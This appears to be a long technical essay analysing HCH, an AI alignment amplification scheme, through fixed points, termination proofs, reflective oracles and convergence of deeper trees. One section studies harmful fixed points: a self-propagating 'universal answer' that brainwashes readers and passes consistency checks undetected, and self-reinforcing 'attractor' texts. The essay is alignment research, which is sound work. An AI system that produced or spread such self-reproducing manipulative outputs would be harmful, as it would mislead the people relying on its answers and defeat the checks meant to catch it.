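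If the graph has no cycles, every chain of questions ends, but a cycle doesn't prove that some chain is endless. The arrows include questions that Hugh would send only after certain replies, which he may never get. The Hugh who traces the statistic without checking dates has cycles in his graph even if he never misreads a footnote. Even when a cycle does produce an endless chain, there may be only one fixed point, as with the Hugh who always writes "0". Each cycle therefore needs a closer look, and it is often simplest to change the strategy to remove it.

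A person can draw a graph of kinds of question, with a number attached to each, but not a graph with a dot for every possible one-gigabyte file. "Find the total of k ledgers" leads to "find the total of k−1 ledgers", which is the same kind of question, so the graph has a loop. This loop must end because k falls each time around and can't go below 1. Every loop needs this check. If two loops share a kind of question, it isn't enough for each to lower a different number, because one loop might raise the number the other lowers. The checker with lemmas and cases avoids this by never raising the number of lemmas.

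Software can enforce such a rule instead of relying on the caller to follow it. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) replaces the free-form code of recursive language models with a fixed program that splits the prompt, and proves that the recursion terminates if each split makes the pieces smaller. Its system beat ordinary recursive language models in 29 of 36 model-task comparisons and was 3.3 to 4.1 times faster. The fixed program also left the models fewer decisions to make, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from guaranteed termination. The equivalent for a human would be a form that only sends questions he has shown to be smaller, which would block some useful questions as well as those that could start endless chains.

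### Why no test covers every case

No general procedure can decide whether chains end if questions can be any length. The proof also assumes that programs Hugh writes can run while his clock is stopped, so that he can copy and check long files. It uses Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite list of rules that determine the machine's next step from its current state and the symbol under the head.

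Suppose a question to Hugh contains a Turing machine's rules, current state, head position and tape contents. If the Turing machine has halted, he writes "halted". Otherwise he works out one step, asks his own machine the same question with the new state, position and tape, and copies out the reply. McBride defines a Turing machine's run recursively in this way, with one call per step. Each question describes the Turing machine one step after the previous question, so Hugh's tree finishes if and only if the Turing machine halts. A procedure that could always tell whether a tree finishes could therefore tell whether any Turing machine halts, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this.

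Whether the fixed-point equation has a unique solution is also undecidable. If the Turing machine halts, the last copy writes "halted", and every table that solves the equation must have this answer all the way up the chain. If it never halts, the answer can be any text, as long as every copy in the chain gives the same one. A general test for uniqueness would therefore decide whether Turing machines halt.

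Deciding whether all of a particular Hugh's trees finish is no easier than deciding whether one of them does, as a small change to the example shows. Fix one Turing machine, and let each question be a record of its run so far, starting from a blank tape. Hugh writes "invalid" if the record contains a mistake. Otherwise, he writes "halted" if the machine has halted, and adds one step and asks again if it hasn't. Every invalid record has a tree that finishes at once, and every correct record belongs to the same run. So all the trees finish if and only if this Turing machine halts.

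These proofs don't apply if every file must fit into a gigabyte, or if the time spent copying files counts against Hugh's two days. He can then send only finitely many different questions, so one could in principle follow each chain until it ended or repeated, but there are too many questions for this to help in practice. The proofs also don't rule out showing that every chain ends under a particular strategy, as we did for the ledgers.

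Including a time that decreases with each call ensures that the chain of questions ends. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) simulates a Turing machine with recursive calls that each carry a time t and make further calls only about time t−1. The calls must stop at time 0, so the depth of the recursion grows in proportion to the number of steps simulated. Because calls are repeated, their total number can still grow exponentially with the running time unless the system stores and reuses each result. The countdown is a form of recursion budget, and it changes the question. A copy can find out what the Turing machine is doing after t steps, but if it is still running then, he hasn't learned whether it ever halts.

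## Loops and questions about the machine's own answer

A cycle in the graph of questions shows only that a chain of questions might go on forever. To find out what HCH does on a cycle, we can solve the fixed-point equation for the questions on it. The shortest cycles come from questions about the machine's own answer.

### Three loops and their equations

Suppose someone asks Hugh, "Will the machine answer 'yes' to this question?" The obvious way to find out is to type the question into the machine. Whatever it replies is correct, so Hugh repeats the reply. Let x be the probability that the table gives "yes", and 1 − x the probability that it gives "no". Hugh then also writes "yes" with probability x. The fixed-point equation for this question is therefore x = x, which holds for every value from 0 to 1.

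Changing one word gives the question "Will the machine answer 'no' to this question?" If the reply is "no", the correct answer is "yes", and if the reply is "yes", the correct answer is "no". Hugh is as honest as before, so he now always writes the opposite of what he reads. The equation becomes x = 1 − x. A definite answer requires x to be 0 or 1, and neither satisfies the equation. If x can be any probability, the only solution is x = 1/2.

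A loop can also run through two questions. Suppose one question is whether a vaccine will halve malaria deaths within ten years, and another is whether new anti-malarial drugs will. Hugh believes that the two projects will succeed or fail together, and whichever question he gets, he thinks the other is easier to judge. So he answers the vaccine question by asking about the drugs and repeating the reply, and he answers the drug question by asking about the vaccine. If v and d are the probabilities of "yes" to the vaccine and drug questions, the equations are v = d and d = v. Any table that gives both questions the same probability of "yes" is a fixed point.

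Finite trees behave quite differently from these solutions. In the table below, unaided Hugh says "yes" to everything except the drug question.

| Question | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Fixed points (chance of "yes") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the machine answer "yes"? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | any |
| Will the machine answer "no"? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 50% only |
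| Will the vaccine work? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | any, the same as for the drugs |
| Will the drugs work? | no | yes | no | yes | no | any, the same as for the vaccine |

Only the first row agrees with a fixed point at every depth. The opposing Hugh has one fixed point, and his finite trees never reach it unless unaided Hugh says "yes" exactly half the time. If unaided Hugh says "yes" with probability 3/4, the probability of "yes" alternates between 75% and 25% as depth increases. For the malaria questions, no tree in the table gives the two projects the same answer, though every fixed point does. The least fixed point is "no reply" in all four rows, because every copy begins by asking another.

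In longer loops of this kind, any number of yes-or-no questions form a ring, and Hugh answers each one with either the reply to the next or its opposite. Going once around the ring flips the answer as many times as there are opposites. If that number is even, the probability x of "yes" to any one question only has to satisfy x = x, so there are two tables of definite answers and a continuous range of mixtures between them. If it is odd, the loop looks paradoxical, but x = 1 − x has exactly one solution, which gives every question in the ring a 50% chance of "yes".

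### Why a solution always exists

The opposing Hugh has a fixed point only if his answers can be probabilistic. Under the finiteness assumptions, allowing probabilities guarantees a fixed point for every possible Hugh. Suppose there are N questions and K possible answers, and that Hugh sends at most B questions while answering any one question. A policy is then a point in N × K-dimensional space, and the set of policies is closed, bounded and convex.

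Each query has at most N possible questions and K possible replies, so there are at most (N × K)^j sequences of j queries. Since j can't exceed B, the formula for T(p) has finitely many terms. Each entry of T(p) is therefore a polynomial in the entries of p, so T is continuous. T(p) is also a policy, because none of its terms is negative and its probabilities for each question add up to 1. They add up to 1 because Hugh always hands in exactly one answer, counting a blank page as an answer.

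So T is a continuous map from the set of policies to itself. L. E. J. Brouwer proved in the early 1910s that any continuous map from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space to itself has at least one fixed point, which is a point that the map sends to itself. T therefore has at least one fixed point.

A more elementary proof works for a single yes-or-no question. Let f(x) be the probability that Hugh writes "yes" when the table gives "yes" with probability x. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1. Since f is continuous, the difference is 0 for some x from 0 to 1.

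Without the finiteness assumptions, a consistent policy may not exist. Suppose Hugh is asked to name a whole number from 1 upward, and he asks the machine the same question and adds 1 to its reply. If there is no largest number he can write, no policy is consistent, even a randomized one. The number 1 must have probability 0, because no reply leads to it. The number 2 comes only from 1, so it also has probability 0, and so does every number after it. But the probabilities have to add up to 1.

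A limit on the number of queries matters for a similar reason. Suppose Hugh puts his own question to the machine until it replies "yes", and then writes "no". If the table gives "yes" any chance, he eventually sees one and writes "no", so the chance of "yes" should have been 0. But if it is 0, he asks forever and writes nothing. Hugh's deadline prevents this. If he gives up after 1,000 replies of "no" and writes "yes", the chance x of "yes" must satisfy x = (1 − x)^1000, whose only solution is about half a percent.

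### What the theorem leaves open

Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that a fixed point is unique, as the repeating Hugh shows, or that it makes sense. If the Hugh who adds 1 goes back to 1 after reaching a million, there is exactly one fixed point. It gives each number from 1 to a million the same chance, because every number must be as likely as the one before it. That policy is consistent, but it doesn't reflect anyone's judgment.

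The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way of finding a solution. Suppose someone asks Hugh for a number between 2 and 92 that divides 8,633. He types in the question and checks the reply with one division. If the reply is in the range and divides 8,633, he copies it out. Otherwise he writes the next number up, or 2 if the reply is 92 or isn't a number in the range. The only right answer is 89, since 8,633 is 89 × 97. Always answering "89" is the only consistent policy, even among policies that assign probabilities to answers, because applying the consult map 90 times to any starting table moves all the probability to 89, and a fixed point must stay the same when the map is applied.

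The loop picks out the correct answer here even though no copy in the endless tree ever does a division, since each is still waiting for the one below. A finite tree has to search for the answer. If unaided Hugh guesses 2, the trees of depth 0 to 4 answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the tree of depth 87 answers 89. The same recipe works for any puzzle with a finite list of candidate solutions that Hugh can check quickly. A fast general method for finding fixed points would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can do that.

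### Reflective oracles

Programs that reason about one another face the same difficulty. If program A simulates program B to predict it, and B simulates A, neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposed a way around this a few months before Christiano's post on HCH. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. The paper's oracle takes a program M and a number p between 0 and 1, and reports whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle.

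The oracle is reflective if, for any program M that always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, it returns 1 when M outputs 1 with probability above p and 0 when that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either at random, with any odds. Each call is independent of the others, even when a program repeats the same query, just as each question to Hugh's machine goes to a fresh copy.

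The paper's test case, another form of the opposing Hugh, is a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2 and then outputs the opposite of the reply. If its chance of outputting 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would always return 1 and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction. A chance below 1/2 fails in the same way. So the chance is exactly 1/2, the one case where the oracle may randomize, and the oracle must return 0 and 1 with equal probability.

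Proving that such an oracle exists takes a stronger theorem than Brouwer's, which requires a continuous map. Here the map isn't continuous, because the oracle's reply jumps from 0 to 1 as M's probability passes p. At exactly p the oracle may randomize with any odds, so the map allows every value from 0 to 1 there. Kakutani's fixed point theorem covers maps of this kind, and Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version because there are infinitely many programs.

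They also give a more elementary proof for a finite set of queries, under nearly the same conditions we used for HCH. Each program must call the oracle a bounded number of times, and only with queries from the set. The chance that a program outputs 1 is then a polynomial in the oracle's probabilities, just as Hugh's answers are polynomials in the entries of the table. For n queries and a limit of B calls, they build a game with n × (2B + 1) players. Any Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone, gives the oracle's probabilities for those n queries. Some players only copy others, because a program that repeats a query needs an independent draw each time.

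A reflective oracle could also supply a fixed point of HCH if some program with coin tosses, called the simulator, can simulate Hugh's behavior. When the simulated Hugh sends a question, the simulator uses the oracle to draw a reply with the same probabilities that the simulator would produce for that question. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that a program with oracle access can make such draws and that each finishes with probability 1. Since Hugh sends a limited number of questions, the simulator also finishes, so the oracle's probabilities for it are its true ones. The simulated Hugh is then consulting a table of his own answers, as a fixed point requires. This works for yes-or-no questions, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the definition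 of a reflective oracle to any finite list of possible outputs.

The construction also works for infinitely many questions, so in that respect it goes further than the Brouwer argument. But it gives one HCH for each reflective oracle, and there are many reflective oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs has an oracle that makes the players follow it. Suppose two players each win a dollar if they choose the same side of a coin. They can both choose heads, both choose tails, or both toss, and each of these equilibria has its own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know about. Game theorists need this because each player must be able to predict the others. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, rely on it for learning agents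 that predict themselves as well as one another. For HCH, however, the choice of a fixed point is still an open question, and an oracle makes that choice without using anyone's considered judgment.

Hugh's machine gives him an answer, while a reflective oracle compares a probability with a threshold. Ten well-chosen queries to an oracle determine a probability to within 1/1,024 by repeated halving. Ten replies from Hugh's machine leave a typical error of about 16 percentage points when the true figure is near one half. The thresholds can also change the set of solutions. For example, a program might ask whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 1/2 and output the reply. If that chance is above 1/2, the oracle always returns 1, so the chance must be 1. By the same reasoning, a chance below 1/2 must be 0. The program has three solutions, 0, 1/2 and 1, whereas the repeating Hugh has a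 solution for every value of x.

Hughs who never finish need separate treatment. Kusum's definition requires the oracle to choose a number q that is at least the chance that the program outputs 1, and at most 1 minus the chance that it outputs 0. The oracle therefore assigns any probability the program loses by running forever to one output or the other. Under this rule, the earlier Hugh who asks until he sees a "yes" and then writes "no", with no deadline, has a consistent policy in which the oracle always answers "no". He asks forever, and the oracle assigns all the missing probability to "no", though he never writes it. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the assignment can be entirely arbitrary for a program that never outputs anything and never calls the oracle. "No reply" would be a more useful result for someone who wanted Hugh's judgment.

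Reflective oracles are also uncomputable. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes an algorithm that builds one by trial and error. It fixes approximate answers for the first query, then the first two, and so on, backtracking whenever it finds an inconsistency. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell from the output when they have. The paper also proves that a reflective oracle can't be used to decide whether programs halt, because its random replies remove too much information.

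A reflective oracle also differs from HCH in that it randomizes by definition. The opposing Hugh tosses no coins, so no copy in his tree could answer "yes" with 50% probability. To get the same result for HCH, we would have to let the machine be random when the man it imitates is not, which goes beyond Christiano's description of it as a perfect imitation.

### The universal answer

If an equation has several solutions, some of them might be harmful. In the comments under Christiano's post, cousin_it gave two examples. In one, the machine returns a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes its reader into returning the same text. In the other, it returns an irrational conviction, such as that God exists, along with a claim that it can't communicate the proof. He then asked what the set of fixed points looks like, and whether an approximation to HCH would lead to the right one.

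Christiano replied that he wouldn't count on a method avoiding bad solutions by itself, and that you have to do work to rule them out. He didn't say what work, but the examples suggest some of it.

Consider the universal answer first, and call the text M. A table with M in every entry is a fixed point if Hugh consults the machine about every question and always succumbs. If he answers even one question alone, the entry for that question can't be M, unless he would have written M by himself. But M can survive on questions whose chains never end, and it doesn't have to be very persuasive. Suppose every copy asks ten questions, the chains never end, each appearance of M in a reply has a one-in-five chance of persuading the reader to write M, and nobody writes M otherwise. If x is the chance that a copy writes M, then

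x = 1 − (1 − 0.2x)¹⁰.

One solution is x = 0, where M never appears. Another is x ≈ 0.84, where most of the answers are M. If each appearance of M persuaded at most one reader in ten, x = 0 would be the only solution, because for any x above 0, ten replies would persuade Hugh with probability below x.

In the bad solution, nobody composed M. Every copy who writes it does so because he read it, and the copy he got it from had read it too. This can't happen in a finite tree, because at least one of the copies who write M has no other such copy below him and must have thought of it himself. It can't happen in the least fixed point either, which includes only answers from trees that finish. Choosing one of these readings, or making Hugh ask only smaller questions so that the fixed point is unique, therefore excludes every solution in which nobody composed M. Making some copies answer without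 the machine has a similar effect on loops, since each reply then traces back to a person who worked on the question.

A conviction that can't be put into words can sustain itself without brainwashing. Suppose Hugh asks the machine whether God exists and reads that a copy of him, after two days' thought, is sure that God does but can't explain why. Hugh respects his own judgment, which is the premise of HCH, so he adopts the conclusion and, having no argument to pass on, writes the same message. The opposite conviction would sustain itself just as well. Like the repeating Hugh, he is only copying the machine's answer, but he thinks he is deferring to evidence, although every copy has only another copy's word. The Hugh looking for a factor also copies replies, but he tests each one first and so rejects wrong ones. To be safe when he can't check an answer, Hugh would have to disregard a copy's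 assurance unless it came with reasons he could examine.

So cousin_it was right that harmful solutions can exist, and Christiano was right not to expect a solver to avoid them. The equation doesn't favor a good solution over a bad one. Testing whether the machine answers as Hugh would with its help can't expose M, because M passes that test perfectly. Excluding M requires changing how Hugh works or adopting a reading other than the bare fixed point.

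Well-founded questions give less protection against a text that does have an author. A copy of Hugh deep in a finite tree may write something persuasive and wrong while working on a hard question, and his answer can travel up the tree. If the questions are well-founded, the only fixed point then contains that answer. Well-foundedness makes HCH's answer unique, but it doesn't ensure that Hugh can resist such a text.

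## Whether deeper and deeper trees approach one answer

If every chain of questions ends, all sufficiently deep trees give exactly the same answer. If some chains go on forever, adding a level can change the answer at any depth, and the tables HCH₀, HCH₁, HCH₂, … may not converge.

### Cycles

Suppose first that Hugh always does the same thing in the same situation. With N questions and K possible answers there are K^N different tables, so at least two of the first K^N + 1 tables in the sequence are identical. Each table is the consult map applied to the one before it, so the same tables follow a repeated table each time it appears, and from some depth onward the sequence cycles. The trees settle on a fixed point if the cycle contains only one table; otherwise they never settle.

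If Hugh writes the opposite of the machine's reply, the tables of answers repeat every two levels. If he adds 1 to the machine's number and goes back to 1 after a million, they repeat every million levels. The cycle can be long even with few questions and only two possible answers. Suppose the questions form six rings of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 questions, and Hugh answers each question by repeating the machine's reply to the next one in its ring. Because the ring sizes are prime, the answers in a ring first repeat after as many levels as the ring has questions, unless unaided Hugh gives them all the same answer. If unaided Hugh gives both answers in every ring, the table of all 41 answers repeats every 30,030 levels, which is the product of the six sizes.

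A commenter who treated HCH as a map between lookup tables pointed out that the sequence must end in a cycle, though it can take a very long time to get there. He also noted that the conversation inside the tree can oscillate even when the policy is fixed. For example, if the table's answer to both malaria questions is "yes", the copies still ask about vaccines and drugs in turn.

If Hugh's answers are random, the trees may not even end in a cycle. Suppose someone asks him, "Is this question controversial?" He puts it to twenty copies, and the more evenly they split, the likelier he is to say "yes". If k of them say "yes", he does so with probability k(20 − k)/100, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous reply. There are 380 ways to pick a first and a second copy from the twenty, and each pair has a chance p(1 − p) that the first says "yes" and the second "no". The average of k(20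 − k) is therefore 380p(1 − p), and each level turns p into

3.8p(1 − p).

This is a logistic map, a standard example of chaos. Its fixed points are 0 and about 74%, and it pushes nearby values away from both. If unaided Hugh says "yes" 60% of the time, Hugh at depth 1 says it 91% of the time. If unaided Hugh says "yes" 61% of the time, Hugh at depth 1 says it 90% of the time. By depth 9, starting from 60% gives 88%, while starting from 61% gives 24%.

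### Mixing earlier layers

The same commenter thought the answers would converge to a stable distribution if each layer were trained on a random mix of several earlier layers. He gave no proof, and whether he is right depends on how many questions Hugh asks.

In the simplest mix, each reply comes from one of the previous two layers with equal probability. If the opposing Hugh says "yes" at depth 0 and therefore "no" at depth 1, his chance of saying "yes" at depths 2 to 6 is 50%, 75%, 38%, 44% and 59%, and it approaches one half as the depth increases. Mixing works here because Hugh sends only one question, so a single chain of copies runs from the top of the tree to the bottom. Each link skips one level or none at random, which makes the number of copies in the chain random too. In a deep tree that number is about equally likely to be odd or even, so the two answers in the cycle average out.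 The same argument covers cycles of any length, provided that no copy asks more than one question.

The conjecture can fail when Hugh asks more questions. Suppose he puts his yes-or-no question to seven copies and gives the opposite of the majority answer. The only fixed point is again one half, but mixing two layers allows a cycle in which the chance of "yes" is about 50%, then 80%, then 20%, then 50% again. Starting from an unaided "yes", depths 9, 10 and 11 give 87%, 19% and 43%.

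To see why, let s be the number of points by which Hugh's chance of "yes" falls when the machine's rises by one point from one half. For seven copies, s is about 2.2. If dₙ is the distance from one half at depth n and each layer mixes the previous k, then close to one half

dₙ = −(s/k) × (dₙ₋₁ + … + dₙ₋ₖ).

Small swings die out exactly when s is less than k. Two layers are enough for the Hugh who asks one copy, since his s is 1, but the Hugh who asks seven needs at least three. Because s grows without limit as Hugh asks more copies, no fixed number of layers is enough for every Hugh.

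### Limits are fixed points

If the tables approach a limit, that limit is a fixed point, as Harth's is, because the consult map is continuous. The continuity depends on Hugh asking at most B questions. If a change in the machine alters each reply with probability at most δ, he sees a difference with probability at most Bδ, so a small enough change hardly affects his answers.

Without a limit on the number of questions, this can fail. Suppose Hugh has no deadline and asks the machine the same yes-or-no question he was given. If the reply is "yes", he tosses a coin to choose his answer. If it is "no", he repeats the question until he gets a "yes", and then writes "no". As long as unaided Hugh has some chance of saying "yes", every finite tree finishes, and each level halves the chance of "yes". The tables approach one that always gives "no". But if Hugh consulted that table, he would keep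 asking forever and never write an answer, so the limit isn't a fixed point.

### A vote among three copies

When there are several fixed points, the base case can decide which one the trees approach. If Hugh only passes his question on, each different unaided answer gives a different limit. That Hugh does no work, but the limit can also depend on the base case when Hugh takes a reasonable precaution.

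Suppose Hugh distrusts his first impression of a yes-or-no question, so he puts the same question to three independent copies and reports the majority. If each copy says "yes" with probability p, all three do so with probability p³, and exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p). Each level therefore turns p into

3p² − 2p³.

A fixed point must satisfy 3p² − 2p³ = p, which rearranges to p(1 − p)(2p − 1) = 0, so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. The expression p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is also the change in p from one level to the next. It is positive between 1/2 and 1 and negative between 0 and 1/2, so each level moves p further from 1/2 unless p is already at a fixed point.

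| Depth | Unaided Hugh says "yes" 60% of the time | Unaided Hugh says "yes" 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 72% | 28% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

As the trees get deeper, the probability that Hugh says "yes" approaches one if unaided Hugh leans toward "yes" at all, and zero if he leans toward "no". The limit is the fixed point at one half only if unaided Hugh is exactly undecided. The finite trees therefore do converge, but if HCH is defined as their limit, the unaided copies of Hugh at the bottom determine its answer. If unaided Hugh says "yes" 51% of the time on a good day and 49% on a bad one, the limit depends on which day the machine imitates.

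This is a poor fit for a definition of enlightened judgment. Nobody above the bottom thinks about the question, so the deep tree's confidence comes entirely from counting first impressions. The tree is also an inefficient way to count them. At depth 4 it has 81 people at the bottom and 40 above them, and it turns a 60% lean into 90%. A majority vote of the same 81 people would give about 97%. Either method helps if the first impression is more often right than wrong, and makes things worse if it is more often wrong, as in Condorcet's jury theorem.

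Comparing two shallow trees doesn't show which answer deeper trees approach. If unaided Hugh says "yes" 50.1% of the time, the probability of "yes" is only 50.8% at depth 5, but it rises to 56% at depth 10, 86% at depth 15 and 99% at depth 17.

The bottom level matters less if every Hugh contributes his own judgment. Suppose Hugh asks only two copies and casts the third vote himself, voting "yes" 60% of the time. If each copy says "yes" with probability x, the majority says "yes" with probability 0.6(2x − x²) + 0.4x², or 1.2x − 0.2x². This is larger than x for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so the probability of "yes" approaches 1 as the trees deepen, from any starting value above 0. Even if the Hugh at the bottom says "yes" only 40% of the time because he has no machine, the next four levels give 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. The limit now depends on the opinion Hugh forms at every level, though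 the probability of "yes" rises to 100% instead of settling at his own 60%.

All of this depends on the copies' answers varying. If Hugh always answers the question the same way, p is 0 or 1, and a vote among three copies gives the same answer as one copy. Reusing answers can have the same effect. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organization that studied how to build complex reasoning out of short tasks, mentions storing each human response and reusing it whenever the same input recurs. If the system reused the first copy's reply for the other two, every vote would be unanimous and the chance of "yes" would stay at 60% at every depth.

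### Reliability in larger trees

Ought considers a procedure that can call a human worker at most n times, for 15 minutes each, and describes HCH as the limit where n is unbounded. Ought would like a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality, some finite amount of computation reaches that quality. Convergence alone doesn't provide this guarantee. If Hugh leans toward the wrong answer, the majority vote still converges, but every extra call makes the result worse.

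Ought also points out that more calls make it likelier that one of them fails, so a system must amplify reliability along with capability. Consider the ledgers again, and suppose Hugh adds up a ledger correctly 95% of the time. If one mistake spoils the total, four ledgers come out right 81% of the time and twenty only 36% of the time. Majority voting can repair this. Suppose Hugh still adds up the last ledger himself, but asks three copies for the total of the others and uses the figure that at least two of them give. If r is the chance that a copy is right, his own chance is

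0.95 × (3r² − 2r³).

This is 95% for a single ledger and stays above 94% however many ledgers there are. Here the vote corrects mistakes at each level before they can accumulate.

But the repair fails if Hugh makes a mistake with more than one ledger in nine. The equation r = (1 − e) × (3r² − 2r³), where e is his error rate, then has no solution above 0, and reliability falls toward 0 as the number of ledgers grows. Voting also takes many copies of Hugh. With twenty ledgers, about 1.2 billion copies each have to add up the first one.

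### Attractors

The vote for "yes" grows stronger with each level because Hugh's way of working feeds the answer back to him. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argued that ordinary human psychology could also amplify things much less clear-cut than a yes or a no. Assuming perfect imitations of a person who works for about two weeks, and a computer large enough to let every tree finish, he asked whether the answers would be any good.

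Steiner uses the term "attractor" for a relatively small set of texts where reading any text in the set leads a person to write a text in the set. His simplest example contains only the empty text, for a person who does nothing unless prompted. Another consists of very sad texts, if reading something very sad reliably makes the person write something very sad.

Each copy in HCH sends his first question before he gets any reply, so it depends only on the question he received. These first questions form a chain down the tree, and the tree can finish only if the chain reaches a copy who asks nothing. In Steiner's example, the questions about malaria never reach such a copy. But a chain can also drift into sad questions and still end, because some copy answers his sad question without help. An attractor may therefore affect what the copies think about without preventing the tree from finishing.

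The effect of answers passing up the tree is harder to determine because a copy's answer also depends on his question. Steiner doubted that any small set of replies would reproduce itself whatever the question, so he defined a "probable attractor" as a set that reproduces itself with high probability, given the usual variation in everything else, and that may last for only a limited number of levels. If the chance of staying in the set is 90% at each level, a run lasts ten levels on average. A run has some chance of lasting forever only if the chance of leaving falls quickly enough from level to level. For example, if the chances of leaving at successive levels are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the answers stay in the set forever with probability one half.

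Steiner remarked that HCH isn't quite an iterated function. A commenter objected that it is one if the function acts on whole policies, as the consult map does. The reply was that the map's fixed points matter less than the properties that pass from the answers a person reads to the answer he writes.

A finite version of the "universal answer" makes this concrete. Suppose each copy above the bottom asks ten questions, and each sad reply has a one-in-five chance of making him write a sad answer. Suppose also that everyone, including unaided Hugh at the bottom, has a one-in-a-hundred chance of writing one unprompted. If xₙ is the chance of a sad answer at depth n, then x₀ is 0.01 and

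xₙ = 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.2xₙ₋₁)¹⁰.

While sad answers are rare, each level multiplies their share by roughly two or a little more. They make up 40% of answers at depth 5 and 84% at depth 10. Every tree finishes, and if the questions are well-founded with ten levels below the top, the fixed point is unique. Sad answers spread only if one sad reply produces, on average, more than one in the level above. If a sad reply affected only one reader in twenty, the share would stay at about 2% at any depth.

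Steiner thought that the most durable attractors would be self-repairing, so that a slightly altered text would lead the reader back to the usual pattern. A sequence of flashing lights that brainwashes people into passing it on is a bad candidate, because a small error would break it. He expected durable attractors to look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11". His candidates include ways of framing a problem, emotional tones, convincing arguments for working on something else, apparent solutions that seem too important not to pass on, and seductive conspiracy theories. Most of these aren't bad in themselves. He worried that what survives many rounds of reading and rewriting will reflect human weaknesses more than good reasoning, even if nobody in the tree has bad intentions.

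Steiner's worry about attractors depends on numbers that nobody has measured. He called most of the discussion speculation and noted that attractors matter only if they are large and the tree is deep compared with the number of levels they take to form. But the worry can apply even to a finite tree with a single fixed point, so the usual ways of making HCH well defined don't resolve it.

He also doubted that Hugh could escape an unproductive frame of mind by searching harder, since every copy would start in it too. Hugh could send copies to search widely for arguments that would change his mind, but the arguments that reached him would tend to be those best at spreading through the tree. A commenter who agreed with much of this thought plain human incompetence was a bigger problem than harmful texts, and compared HCH to a giant bureaucracy with the usual failings.

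### Whether ordinary research is any safer

Another commenter replied that the same objection applies to human research. She argued that if people could plausibly solve a problem, a sufficiently reliable and amplified imitation of them should solve it too. If the imitation is bound to end up in a strange attractor, so are the people. She conceded that the imitation might differ in important ways, for instance because each copy has only two weeks and must work on a piece of the problem.

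Steiner agreed that a person's ordinary passage through time also has probable attractors, but he named several differences. HCH is a psychological "monoculture", in which everyone shares the same blind spots. Its members can pass each other only short messages, which hold far less than a person remembers from one day to the next, and each member must produce something that looks like an answer. He expected the monoculture to make attractors larger, longer-lived and stranger, and the restrictions on messages to move the results away from what people normally produce.

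The commenter thought the last of these wasn't a real constraint, because Hugh can decide what counts as an answer. He could ask for the most useful thoughts he can have in a million iterations. The copy who gets this question asks for the most useful thoughts in 999,999 iterations, studies the reply, and spends the rest of his time improving it. A copy with one iteration left just thinks. Reading the earlier work takes time, but longer iterations would leave more time for new work. As for the monoculture, the machine could imitate a group of people instead of one.

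The relay is well-founded because the number of remaining iterations falls by one each time. Its million two-week shifts could represent about 38,000 years of work, but an attractor could take hold in any of them. Suppose that in each shift a sound line of thought has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning into a seductive mistake, and that the next copy sees through such a mistake one time in ten. In the long run, the notes contain the mistake about 1% of the time. If a copy sees through it only one time in ten thousand, the figure is 91%. Neither figure depends on the quality of the first notes.

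The same arithmetic applies to human research, so the commenter is right that HCH doesn't introduce the risk. Steiner's point about monoculture concerns the rate of recovery. When one person's particular weaknesses make a mistake convincing to them, a colleague with different weaknesses may notice it, but another copy of the same person probably won't. Imitating a group should therefore help to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Steiner thought these problems had fairly obvious solutions for true imitations of people but would be harder to solve for trained approximations of HCH.

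## Forcing an end: depth caps, recursion budgets and random direct answers

Several of the difficulties so far come from trees that never end, so an obvious remedy is to change the rules so that every tree must end. In the comments on *Pointing at Normativity*, his series of posts on how AI systems could learn human norms, Abram Demski wrote that naive infinite HCH might be malign because it is "just some weird fixed point". He would keep the tree finite by giving every question a recursion budget or by having some probability of stopping at random. He wants consistency that comes from "sufficiently humanlike deliberation".

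Demski was replying to a commenter who had contrasted looking for a fixed point with stopping the recursion early, in the hope that by the fourth layer it no longer matters that the first was a crude model of a person. Demski gave no proofs, and several procedures with quite different guarantees fit his description.

### Depth caps and budgets that fall by one

Capping the tree at depth n gives depth-n HCH, which always ends and has a single policy for a given base case. If everyone above the bottom level asks k questions, the tree has 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ people.

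A recursion budget makes the number part of the question. Hugh might receive a question with a budget of 9. Every question he sends must carry a smaller budget, and a Hugh with budget 0 answers without help. The table now needs an entry for each pair of question and budget. Demski is right about budgets because each pair leads only to pairs with smaller budgets. No chain can therefore be longer than the starting budget, and the uniqueness proof for shrinking questions applies to the pairs however Hugh behaves.

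If Hugh always lowers the budget by one and otherwise ignores it, the entry for a question with budget n is the same as its entry in HCHₙ. The budget gives him slightly more freedom than the depth cap, because he can send an easy question with budget 0 and a hard one with budget 8.

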